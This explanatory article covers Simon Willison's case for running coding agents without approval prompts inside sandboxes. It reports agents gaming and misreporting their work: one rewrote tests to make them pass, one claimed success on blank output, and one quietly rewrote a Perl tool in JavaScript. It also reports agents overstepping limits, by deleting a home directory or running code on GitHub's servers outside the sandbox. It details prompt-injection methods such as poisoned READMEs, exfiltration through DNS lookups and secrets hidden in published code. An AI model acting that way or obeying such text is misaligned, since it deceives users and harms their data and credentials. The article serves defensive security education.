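# Simon Willison on coding agents, YOLO mode and sandboxing

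## Prompt injection and the coding agents of 2025

Simon Willison is a software developer and blogger who co-created Django, a framework for building websites, at a local newspaper in Kansas in 2003. He later founded Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data, and in September 2022 he named a newly noticed weakness of language models "prompt injection". Since 2025 he has argued that coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands, are most useful when they work without asking permission, which he calls YOLO mode (for "you only live once"). He has also argued that this is safe only in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, secrets and network addresses a program can reach. One danger is that a stranger can take control of an agent and use its access to the computer it runs on.

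### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison settled on the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", most of which describes ordinary software wrapped around the model. *How coding agents work*, a chapter of the same guide, explains the mechanism. The software sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and the format for requesting one. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the software extracts it, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation as more text. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

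When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent opens the test and the code it covers, runs the test, reads the error message, edits a line and runs the test again. If a different error comes up, it repeats the process. A good part of the appeal is that the developer no longer has to copy errors from a terminal into a chat window and code back out.

Most of this goes through the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and shell access is also the dangerous part. The operating system runs the agent's commands under the user's account, so unless something else restricts it, the agent can read or delete any file the user could, install software and send data anywhere on the internet. Narrower rules on the other tools therefore give little protection. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a November 2025 test of Google's coding tool Antigravity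 by the security firm PromptArmor. Antigravity's file viewer blocked access to a file of cloud credentials, and the model then tried to read the file with a shell command.

Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025. Willison (2025) noted that day that it could read and modify files, execute commands and run tests. By default, it prompted the user for approval before running all but a small set of commands. A user who reads each command can stop commands that the model got wrong as well as commands that someone else injected. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, treats these approval prompts mainly as a guard against injected commands.

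### Trusted and untrusted text

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Riley Goodside published early examples in September 2022. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to ignore that request and print something else. The model did so, and did it again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He does not claim to have discovered the attack. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he said he named it because people were discussing a new class of attack that had no name and he had a blog.

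The weakness arises because the model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file or web page the agent has opened. As Willison (2025) explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source.

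He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers know how to stop. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's username into it. An attacker can enter a username that contains a quotation mark followed by a command to delete a table. The database can't distinguish the attacker's quotation mark from the one meant to end the name, so it runs the command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query, in which they write the command with a placeholder for the username and supply the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

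That works because a database language has a strict grammar that separates values from commands, while English has no such separation between instructions and other text. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. One OpenAI model already had both, but injections in the data still worked on it. By April 2023 he considered the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), he said "prompt injection" had been a bad name from the start, because SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not.

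Developers of chat models put tags around the parts of a conversation to separate the user's words from the system's instructions and the model's own reasoning. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how well the tags work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which Willison discusses in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. They found that models relied more on a passage's style than on its tag, so an attacker could override the tag by imitating the right style. Text written to resemble a model's private reasoning could pass for it, and rewording the text to remove that style cut the average success rate of their attacks from 61% to 10%.

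People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, say to get a recipe for napalm. Willison, whom maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, while an attacker can use prompt injection to steal from a user who typed nothing wrong. Willison complained that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as the vendor's problem.

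### The lethal trifecta

In a post of 16 June 2025, Willison explained when an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. The danger arises when one agent has three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send the data out ("exfiltration").

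Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a mapping library to a website. The developer pays for an online map service and keeps its API key, a password that programs use to identify themselves, in an environment variable, a named setting that programs started from the shell can read. The agent has unrestricted network access. It downloads the library and reads its README, the introductory file. Whoever wrote the README has hidden a paragraph in it telling coding agents that sending the environment variables to a certain web address is a routine setup step. If the agent mistakes this for part of its task, it can print the variables with one command and send them with another. The developer may notice only that the map works. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity worked similarly, but used a web page posing as an integration guide instead of a README.

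Without the key in its environment, the agent can still be tricked by the README into contacting the attacker's server, but it has no key to send. It could still leak the website's source code, if that is private. The drawback is that the agent cannot call the map service and has to test the site against an imitation. Willison recommends a compromise in which the agent sees only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so a thief who steals them gains only a little.

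The developer could instead keep the README, and everything else written by strangers, away from the agent. The attacker then has no way to give the agent instructions, so it can keep both the key and its network access. But an agent restricted to text that its user wrote or checked cannot use an unfamiliar library, read a bug report from the public or search the web. Willison does not think this restriction is realistic, given how people like to use these tools.

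With the network closed, the agent may well obey the README and print the key, but its web request will fail. The agent also loses package downloads, online documentation and, in this example, the map service that the key was for. Willison still considers the route out the easiest of the three to remove, and past fixes support his view. He listed fourteen products in which he had seen such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out.

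The trifecta covers data theft but not destructive commands. An agent that can erase files can do harm without private data or an open network, and Willison warned in his August 2025 talk that exposure to malicious instructions alone could be enough. The README in the example could tell the agent to delete the project, and closing the network would not prevent that. An injection can also put an attacker's program on the machine. In March 2026, PromptArmor reported such a case, which has since been fixed. A user asked an agent made by the data company Snowflake to review a code repository, and instructions at the bottom of the repository's README led the agent to download and run the attacker's code. The agent did not ask for approval because the command began with one that Snowflake had listed as safe. Willison concluded that it is better to assume an agent's commands can do anything the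 operating system allows.

### Why 99% is a failing grade

Several companies sell filters, many of them language models, that scan text for attacks before the agent acts on it. In June 2025 Willison objected that vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. In a talk that August he said even 99% was inadequate, because if defenses against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, our bank accounts would have been emptied decades ago.

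If a filter stops each attack with probability 0.95, the chance that it stops twenty in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which leaves the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Against a 99% filter the attacker needs more attempts, but the chance of at least one success still reaches 63% after a hundred.

This assumes that the tries are independent, each with the same chance of success regardless of the others, but real attempts are not. Sending the same text twenty times to a filter that always returns the same verdict gains nothing, and twenty near-copies count for fewer than twenty independent tries. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. A filter's score also depends on the attacks its maker tested, so the 95% figure may not hold for an attack unlike them. The research group Aim Labs got past the filters on Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant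 with an email that addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In June 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval reported on a public challenge to make an email assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.05%, far below the 1% in Willison's slogan. Willison agreed that the laboratories' training appeared to make injections much harder. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, since somebody with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. That seems right, because the challenge tested only the attacks its volunteers thought of, and perhaps none of them was a specialist with a new technique.

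The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* (September 2025) started from the same unreliability but came to a different conclusion. It compared AI engineers unfavorably with the Victorians, who could not trust their iron and so built their bridges stronger than necessary. It argued that because language models pick their output partly at random, engineers should plan for error rates and safety margins instead of hoping to patch every flaw. It suggested using a more powerful model than the task requires, limiting how many outside queries a system accepts, and withholding the most valuable secrets so that a failure does less damage.

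In his reply, *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) mostly agreed about software built on language models but disagreed about security. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, he wrote, an adversary will find that attack. A bridge's safety margin works because bad iron and heavy loads meet more or less by accident, whereas an attacker looks for weak points on purpose. The only remedy he considered reliable was to remove one of the trifecta's three elements.

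Two of The Economist's suggestions are better than Willison gives them credit for in his reply. Capping outside queries limits the number of tries an attacker gets. Against a filter that stops 95% of attacks, at least one of five tries succeeds about 23% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty tries. The cap doesn't help against an attacker who plants one text where thousands of agents will read it. The second suggestion, withholding secrets, removes private data, one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

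### Rehberger's month of bugs

In August 2025, the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published 29 reports on AI products, most of them coding agents, providing evidence that the problem was common. *Wrap Up*, on his site Embrace the Red, lists the reports by product, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf.

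Some attacks bypassed the approval prompts. Claude Code's pre-approved commands included several that look up internet addresses, and a look-up can carry stolen data in the address. An injection could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file to turn on automatic approval for everything that followed. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found that it had no protection against injected commands.

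Some vendors fixed their products quickly. Willison wrote that an alarming number had done nothing by the end of the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave them, and he guessed that in most of those cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper on the series, attributes the flaws to insufficient isolation, missing human checks and too much reliance on the model's own output as a security control.

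Rehberger's attacks were demonstrations, though. "We've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", Willison told The Economist that September, and he worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened.

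## Why Willison runs agents without approval prompts

Willison took these attacks seriously but still ran coding agents without approval prompts. He gave two reasons in his 30 September post, *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025): answering the prompts is tedious and, more importantly, stopping for them makes an agent much worse at the kind of work it does best.

### Coding agents as brute-force search

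That work is brute-force search, trying one candidate solution after another until one works. The agent needs a clear goal, tools for making attempts, and a test that shows whether an attempt succeeded.

One of his examples is a slow database query. An index, which helps a database find rows without reading the whole table, might speed the query up, but it is hard to know which index will help. The agent times the query, adds an index, times it again, and drops the index if nothing improved. It works in an isolated development environment, so a bad guess does no harm. Willison also suggests using agents to find out why a test fails, upgrade a project's dependencies (the outside packages it relies on), and shrink an oversized Docker container by trying different base images. A person could do any of these tasks, but it would take a lot of tedious trial and error.

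For tools, he mostly relies on shell commands, which models can already use well. To get an agent to use his own screenshot program, he put one example command in a notes file for it, and the agent worked out the variations.

Automated tests matter most, because the agent uses them to decide when to stop. If a test is weak, the agent can stop while the code is still wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In some of these reports, the agent rewrote a test to make it pass instead of fixing the faulty code.

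Approval prompts slow down an agent's search for a working fix. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts works is then about 64%. If each attempt takes three commands of ten seconds each, all twenty take ten minutes. If the agent has to ask before every command and the user takes a minute on average to respond, they take 70 minutes and interrupt the user sixty times. If the user goes to lunch, the search stops at the next prompt until they return.

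Those numbers are invented, but agents do prompt users often. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 112 small tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting, and it stopped for the user an average of 0.9 times per task. Users can tell an agent not to ask again about a certain command, but this helps less than one would expect because agents often write long, one-off commands. A rule that matches the exact command is unlikely to apply again, while a broader rule may permit far more than the user intended.

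### How much protection the prompts give

Many people don't read the prompts anyway, which strengthens the case for switching them off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

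In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading a prompt may not be enough either. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a participant had explicitly approved them.

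They also cite the fact that Claude Code users approve 93% of its prompts. This proves less than it seems to, since most of what an agent asks to do is harmless and even an attentive user would approve most of it. A developer who reads the prompts and refuses the one request in a hundred that would delete something important loses real protection in YOLO mode.

### What can go wrong

Willison listed three risks of leaving an agent unattended in YOLO mode. The agent can run a bad shell command that deletes or mangles something the user cares about. An attacker can use the agent to steal files or secrets, and source code and environment variables are especially exposed. An attacker can also use the machine to join a denial-of-service attack against someone else or to hide the source of another attack.

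Prompt injection can cause all three, but an agent can also run a destructive command without any attacker involved. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model's own wrong action was a cause in 130 cases and prompt injection in 21. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is shell shorthand for that directory. In 80 reports, a user had turned on automatic approval. The reports include only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they can't show how often YOLO mode goes wrong. They probably undercount theft, which is harder to notice than deleted files.

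Willison gave three options for people who want to use YOLO mode anyway: run the agent in a sandbox, run it on someone else's computer, or take the risk. Taking the risk means keeping malicious instructions away from the agent as far as possible and hoping to catch its mistakes in time. "Most people choose option 3", he wrote.

He gave no figures for this, and later surveys don't settle the question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access, but that figure includes people who never use YOLO mode, and a restriction can be much weaker than a sandbox. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. To settle the question, one would need to know how many of those sessions run in a sandbox.

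Willison sometimes took this risk himself. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, published five days later, Willison (2025) wrote that he ran agents in YOLO mode on his own machine when he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach them, and that he needed to get into the habit of using Docker containers. His precaution guarded against attackers but not against the agent's own mistakes, which were the more common cause in the reports above.

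Willison considered a Docker container a reasonable risk for most people, although programs have occasionally escaped from containers. He preferred to run agents on someone else's computer, for example in GitHub Codespaces, which provides a container on a Microsoft server and opens it in the browser. An agent that goes wrong there wastes Microsoft's processor time but cannot touch the files on his laptop. The worst outcomes he could see were an attacker stealing the code he had copied into the environment or the agent pushing bad code to the attached GitHub repository. In 2026 he was still a "very heavy user" of Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code because it also kept the agent off his own computer.

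This suits Willison particularly well because most of his code is already public. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed worked on proprietary or confidential code, and for them a stolen repository could be the most damaging outcome. Moving the agent also does little to protect the third party in Willison's list, because a hijacked agent can attack a website from a rented server as well as from a laptop unless something restricts its network connections.

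### The Fly.io experiment

Some tasks cannot be done without credentials, and for those Willison falls back on his compromise of non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

His example is an application he hosted on Fly.io, a service that runs programs on rented servers. It shut down when nobody was using it and was slow to restart at the next visit. He wanted Claude Code to edit the files that define the application's container, deploy each version and measure how long it took to launch. The goal and the test were clear, but the agent needed a key that could create and run servers at his expense.

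Fly.io lets customers divide an account into organizations. Before letting the agent run, Willison created a new organization for this one investigation, set its budget at $5 and issued an API key that could create or change applications only inside that organization.

The key partly limits two of his three risks. A bad command sent to Fly.io can destroy the experiment's own applications but not his others. Someone who steals the key gets a few dollars of computing and whatever is in the experiment. The key doesn't protect the machine that runs Claude Code, where the agent could still delete files or read other secrets. The risk to other people also remains, because an attacker who controlled the agent could deploy a program on Fly.io that attacks someone else, and the budget would only limit how long it ran. Someone who uses a narrow credential therefore still needs one of the other precautions.

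Willison said the experiment's results "weren't useful enough to describe in more detail". He included it because it first made him think of designing these loops as a skill.

### Three side projects

On 21 October 2025 Willison made the case for YOLO mode in a talk at Claude Code Anonymous, an unofficial meetup in San Francisco. He later published the slides with notes as *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025). He began with why the audience should always use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the Claude Code flag for YOLO mode. The audience cheered at this, but not at the next slide, which introduced the reasons they should never use it. The second half of the talk was about the danger of YOLO mode and about sandboxes.

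Willison told the audience that Claude Code in YOLO mode felt like a completely different product. In the default mode he had to watch it constantly and approve something every few steps, while in YOLO mode he could leave it with a hard problem and do something else. He suspected that many people who saw little value in coding agents had never tried them this way. As evidence, he described three projects from the previous 48 hours.

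In the first, he wanted to run DeepSeek-OCR, a newly released model that reads text from images, on an NVIDIA Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The Spark's unusual combination of processor and graphics chip makes it frustrating to find software that supports both. He started a Docker container on the Spark, ran Claude Code inside it in YOLO mode, and told it what to install, which image to read and what notes to keep. The job took just under 40 minutes; he was actively involved for five to ten of them and had breakfast during the rest. Willison (2025) gives the full story in *Claude Code for web*.

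After 13 minutes the agent gave up because its version of PyTorch, the library the model runs on, did not support the graphics chip. Willison knew from earlier work with the Spark that a suitable version probably existed, and told the agent to look for it. The agent found one and got the model running, then reported success even though its output file contained only blank space. Willison pointed this out in a second message and asked for a zip file of the results in a third.

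Two of Willison's three follow-up messages corrected the agent, and the project would have failed without the first correction. Neither correction involved approving a command. He wrote that he would have quit within minutes if he had had to approve each command. The example supports checking an agent's conclusions more than leaving the agent alone.

For the second project, he used the Claude app on his iPhone to start a task in a container that Anthropic hosts. He wanted to run Python code safely on a server with Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. Programs in the WebAssembly format run in a confined environment. The agent got Pyodide working inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and built and tested a short demonstration. In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) explains that he gives agents full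 network access for such experiments because he keeps them in separate repositories with nothing sensitive in them. He does not review the resulting reports in much detail and calls them "total slop", by which he means AI output published without human review. He argues that the lack of close review matters less for a question like "can this be done?", since a working program answers it. An agent's failure, however, doesn't prove that the thing is impossible.

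The third project was SLOCCount, a tool from 2001 that counts lines of code and estimates what they cost to write. Willison wanted to run its original Perl code in a browser through WebAssembly. He again began on his phone, with the hosted version of Claude Code. Willison (2025) writes in *SLOCCount in WebAssembly* that the result seemed to work and he put it online without reviewing it. Later he found that the agent had given up on Perl, "cheated" and rewritten the tool in JavaScript. He moved to Claude Code on his laptop, where he had more control, and spent about an hour of his own time coaching it to get the Perl version working, which included compiling some parts written in C.

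### Whether YOLO mode saves time

Willison called all three projects "side quests" that he was curious about but would not have prioritized. He said he got a lot of other work done in parallel. He did not try any of the three with approval prompts on, and he picked them for a talk in favor of YOLO mode, so they cannot show how much time it saves on average.

Developers are also poor judges of their own speed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed the coding tool Cursor had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. Willison could fairly answer that they used an early agent interactively, the way of working he complains about. But their mistake is a reason to be cautious about his impressions too.

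A small experiment outside software supports him. *HiLSVA* (2026) tested a system for making scientific visualizations with 12 people. Tasks averaged 9.8 minutes when the agent ran fully automatically, 11.7 minutes in a half-automatic mode, and 13.5 minutes when person and agent shared control. Times varied by three to four and a half minutes within each mode, and there were few participants, so the ranking is only suggestive.

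*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzed real sessions with coding agents, found that sessions in which people and agents wrote the code together were the most cost-efficient, and it suggests that the push toward full autonomy may be counterproductive. This is weaker evidence against Willison than it looks, because people choose how to work according to the task, and someone can write code jointly with an agent and still let it run every command without asking. His claim is also mainly about his attention. An agent that wastes half an hour of computing while he has breakfast may be inefficient, but it takes little of his attention.

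Willison's experience and circumstances also helped. He knew enough about the Spark to rescue the first project, and he would have lost only some time if any of the projects had failed. He disclosed that Anthropic had given him a free Claude subscription to test its features and that NVIDIA had supplied the Spark. When the free subscription ran out that month, he paid $100 a month to keep it.

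## Sandboxes as the way to limit damage

The second half of Willison's October 2025 talk was about making YOLO mode safe. He began with what he called the fundamental rule of prompt injection: developers should assume that anyone who can get text into an agent's context (all of the model's current input) fully controls what the agent does next, including which tools it uses.

Taken literally, this rule is too pessimistic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that, in a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. But the rule is meant for deciding what an agent should be able to reach, and for that the worst case matters more than the average.

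Anthropic also describes a case in which the attacker did have nearly full control. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Little about the request was suspicious, since it came from Claude's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections could have stopped the theft.

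Such limits have to come from something the model cannot override, such as the operating system or a separate machine. Willison told his audience that running agents in a sandbox was the only credible solution. In March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *59 posts tagged "sandboxing"* that he was interested in "deterministic sandboxes that operate outside of the layer of the agent itself". A deterministic sandbox applies the same rule to a command every time, whatever the model has read.

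### Why the network is harder than the files

Willison's slide on sandboxing listed two problems: the filesystem, which he called easy, and network access, which he called "really hard". For most tasks an agent needs one project folder and some installed programs. The user can specify these in advance, and operating systems can already restrict the agent to them.

Network control matters more for preventing theft because it removes the exfiltration part of the lethal trifecta. But an agent solving a problem by trial and error may need a package or manual page that nobody expected. Network permissions are also much less precise than folder permissions, since permission to reach GitHub covers an attacker's repositories as well as the user's.

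Strict network rules can also block legitimate work. In the Hacker News discussion of the talk, one reader complained that Claude Code for web blocked a GitHub address that some setup scripts needed, even after the reader had added GitHub to the allow-list. Willison replied that he had been running a lot of work there in a custom environment that allowed every address.

### Hosted sandboxes

He could do that with little risk because the environment was on Anthropic's servers and most of his code is public. In the talk he repeated his advice to run agents on someone else's computer. His earlier example was GitHub Codespaces, and he now added Claude Code for web, OpenAI's Codex Cloud and Google's Jules.

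A hosted sandbox mostly protects the files on the user's own computer, but anything the user copies into it can still leak, including any API keys the agent needs. Willison told people with sensitive code to think harder about network restrictions, so they still face the difficult task of limiting network access when they use a hosted sandbox.

A hosted agent can also act outside its own container. In August 2026 Willison asked Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code for web, to test a product that runs small virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating system kernels. The hosted environment could not run one, so the agent added a temporary workflow to its branch of the code repository that made GitHub's servers run the tests instead. Willison called this a creative solution, and it did no harm. But an agent with permission to push code to GitHub may also be able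 to run programs on GitHub's machines, where the sandbox's rules do not apply.

### A local sandbox on a Mac

Willison described a sandbox for agents on the user's own computer, which Anthropic had added to Claude Code the day before the talk. On a Mac, it relied on `sandbox-exec`, a little-known Apple command that starts another program under a written policy. He had Claude produce a short example from Anthropic's published code.

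The example policy begins by denying everything. It then lets the program start other programs, read files, and open network connections to a single port on the same computer, where a proxy (a program that relays network requests) is listening. A setting in the command directs programs inside the sandbox to send their web requests to the proxy.

When the agent tries to download a page, its request goes to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and can reach the internet. The proxy fetches the page only if the page's domain is on an allow-list. A malicious program could ignore the proxy setting and try to connect directly, but macOS would refuse because the policy permits connections only to the proxy. Any other program it started would run under the same policy.

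This would stop the README attack described earlier. The agent could still read and print the API key, but the proxy would block the connection to the attacker's address. In Willison's example, only that block protects the key, because the policy lets the agent read any file the user can. A stricter policy would limit the agent to reading named folders. The example also leaves out permission to write to the project folder, which a coding agent would need.

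When an agent tries to reach a new address, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the connection once, every time or not at all. Users therefore still have to answer approval prompts, and anyone who clicks "yes" without reading can let data out.

Willison pointed out that Apple's documentation has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated since at least 2017, which normally warns developers that a tool may go away. OpenAI's Codex used it too, and he hoped Apple would reconsider. A Hacker News commenter, mike_hearn, thought the warning meant only that Apple does not intend the command for public use. Chrome and other popular programs depend on the same underlying functions, which gives Apple a reason to keep them. The commenter still considered a virtual machine the better choice.

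### Anthropic's design in 2026

Anthropic's account from May 2026 describes much the same local design. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the system behind `sandbox-exec`, on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox may read files and may write inside the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Anthropic found that this reduced approval prompts by 84%, which is good evidence for Willison's view that a boundary can replace most approval prompts.

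However, part of Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to sandbox it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get a command to run without the sandbox.

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it did not expect office workers to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Willison often complains that companies document their sandboxes too thinly for him to know how far to trust them, but he called Anthropic's account "fantastic".

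Anthropic also acknowledges a failure in which "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Cowork's allow-list had to include Anthropic's own API, since the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

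Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads each request to its API and passes on only those that carry the session's token. It now treats each entry on an allow-list as permission to do everything that address makes possible. Most users cannot write such a fix for every service they allow, so a short allow-list reduces their risk of theft but does not remove it, especially if any service on the list accepts uploads from strangers.

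### Keeping the real key outside

A sandbox can also keep valuable secrets from the code running inside it. In February 2026 Willison praised Deno Sandbox, a hosted product from the company behind the Deno JavaScript runtime, for how it handles API keys. The user gives the service a key and lists the addresses it can be sent to. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder. When a program sends the placeholder to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key and forwards the request.

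The agent can therefore call a paid service without holding the key. If an injection makes it print all its environment variables and send them to an attacker, the attacker gets a useless string. Fly.io has a project that works the same way, and *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes a similar proxy in Docker's sandbox for coding agents.

This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. A hijacked agent can still ask the approved service to do anything the key permits, such as deleting records or running up a bill. The $5 budget on Willison's Fly.io key limited that kind of damage, so the two precautions work well together. Swapping placeholders also doesn't stop an attacker who supplies their own key, as in the Cowork case.

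### Sprites and checkpoints

Many sandboxes last for only one task, so the next agent has to install everything again. Fly.io's Sprites, released in January 2026, are hosted virtual machines that keep their files between sessions. Willison (2026) reviewed them in *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*. He disclosed that Fly sponsors some of his work, and said it had not asked him to write about Sprites or given him early access.

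A Sprite comes with Claude Code, Codex and other tools installed. It goes to sleep after 30 seconds of inactivity, and Fly estimates that four hours of intensive coding costs about 46 cents. Willison thought the cleverest feature was the checkpoint, a saved copy of the machine's disk that takes about 300 milliseconds to make. The user can save a checkpoint, let an agent work in YOLO mode, and restore it if the agent wrecks something.

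Checkpoints work well for undoing an agent's own destructive mistakes, which were much more common than injections in the incident reports discussed earlier. They cannot recall data that has left the machine or undo a command sent to another service. Anthropic also warns that an injection can end up in a file the agent reads at the start of every session, so the agent reads it again each time. A disposable machine avoids this risk. On a lasting one, restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove the injection, but only if the user notices the problem and knows which checkpoint is clean.

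Sprites have network rules too. Willison's example allows GitHub and npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. Both are reasonable choices for a programmer, but anyone can publish files there, so a user with private code would want tighter rules.

### The agent outside, its code inside

In a Sprite, the agent runs inside the sandbox. Willison chose to keep the agent outside the sandbox for a project with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab. He announced the project on his blog on 17 November 2026. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) explains the design. The agent runs on the user's computer as usual but sends each command to a separate sandbox, which runs it and returns the result. "External" means outside the agent, and the sandbox can be on the same computer.

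He released three prototypes. One runs Linux on a simulated processor inside Node.js, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Quicksand, a Microsoft tool, with the QEMU machine emulator. All three accept commands in the same format, so a user can combine any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi. Commands can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user can make a folder read-only. Commands have no network access unless the user turns on a proxy with an allow-list. The proxy can also add API keys to requests without showing them to the agent.

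Willison argues for keeping the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside can change its own software or surroundings, which leads to odd behavior. He adds that keeping it outside makes the boundary clearer and easier to check. Anthropic had already moved Cowork's agent out of its virtual machine because whenever the machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user fix the problem.

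The arrangement protects the user only if every command goes to the sandbox. Willison's instructions for Pi switch off its built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on the computer. The sandbox also doesn't protect the agent's own software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic fixed the flaws. An external sandbox probably would not have contained the attacks, because the code ran through Claude Code itself.

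Willison was thinking partly of people who want cheaper models or models that run on their own computers. He wrote that the automated checks Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their agents "appear to work well", but those checks are part of the companies' own products and still depend on a model's judgment. Smaller models make more mistakes and are easier to trick, so their users need a sandbox more.

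O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, liked the design but doubted that developers would keep the sandbox closed. Tests for commercial software often need a database or an internal service. If the sandbox cannot reach them, the tests fail, and developers are tempted to allow access to one address after another until little isolation remains. That seems a more likely failure than a clever escape by the agent. Even so, sandboxing had become ordinary advice by then. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), called it "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement".

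### Code that leaves the sandbox

Some readers of the October talk thought Willison had protected the wrong thing. A Hacker News commenter posting as matthewdgreen, the name the cryptographer Matthew Green uses on his blog, pointed out that the agent's code eventually leaves the sandbox. An attacker who has taken over the agent has also influenced the code that the developer will publish or run elsewhere.

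Another reader, daxfohl, replied that approval prompts don't help with this either. That is a fair defense of YOLO mode, since a developer can approve every command without reading the resulting program, but the program may still be unsafe. Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io said developers should review an agent's code as they would a stranger's contribution, and reject it if they aren't sure what it does.

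The commenter doubted that anyone could review thousands of lines a day that carefully, and described a way to steal data even with the network blocked. An attacker could use a prompt injection to get the agent to hide a secret in an inconspicuous part of a website's code, then read it once the developer published the site. Willison conceded that this was "a pretty great exfiltration vector". Keeping the secret out of the sandbox would prevent the theft.

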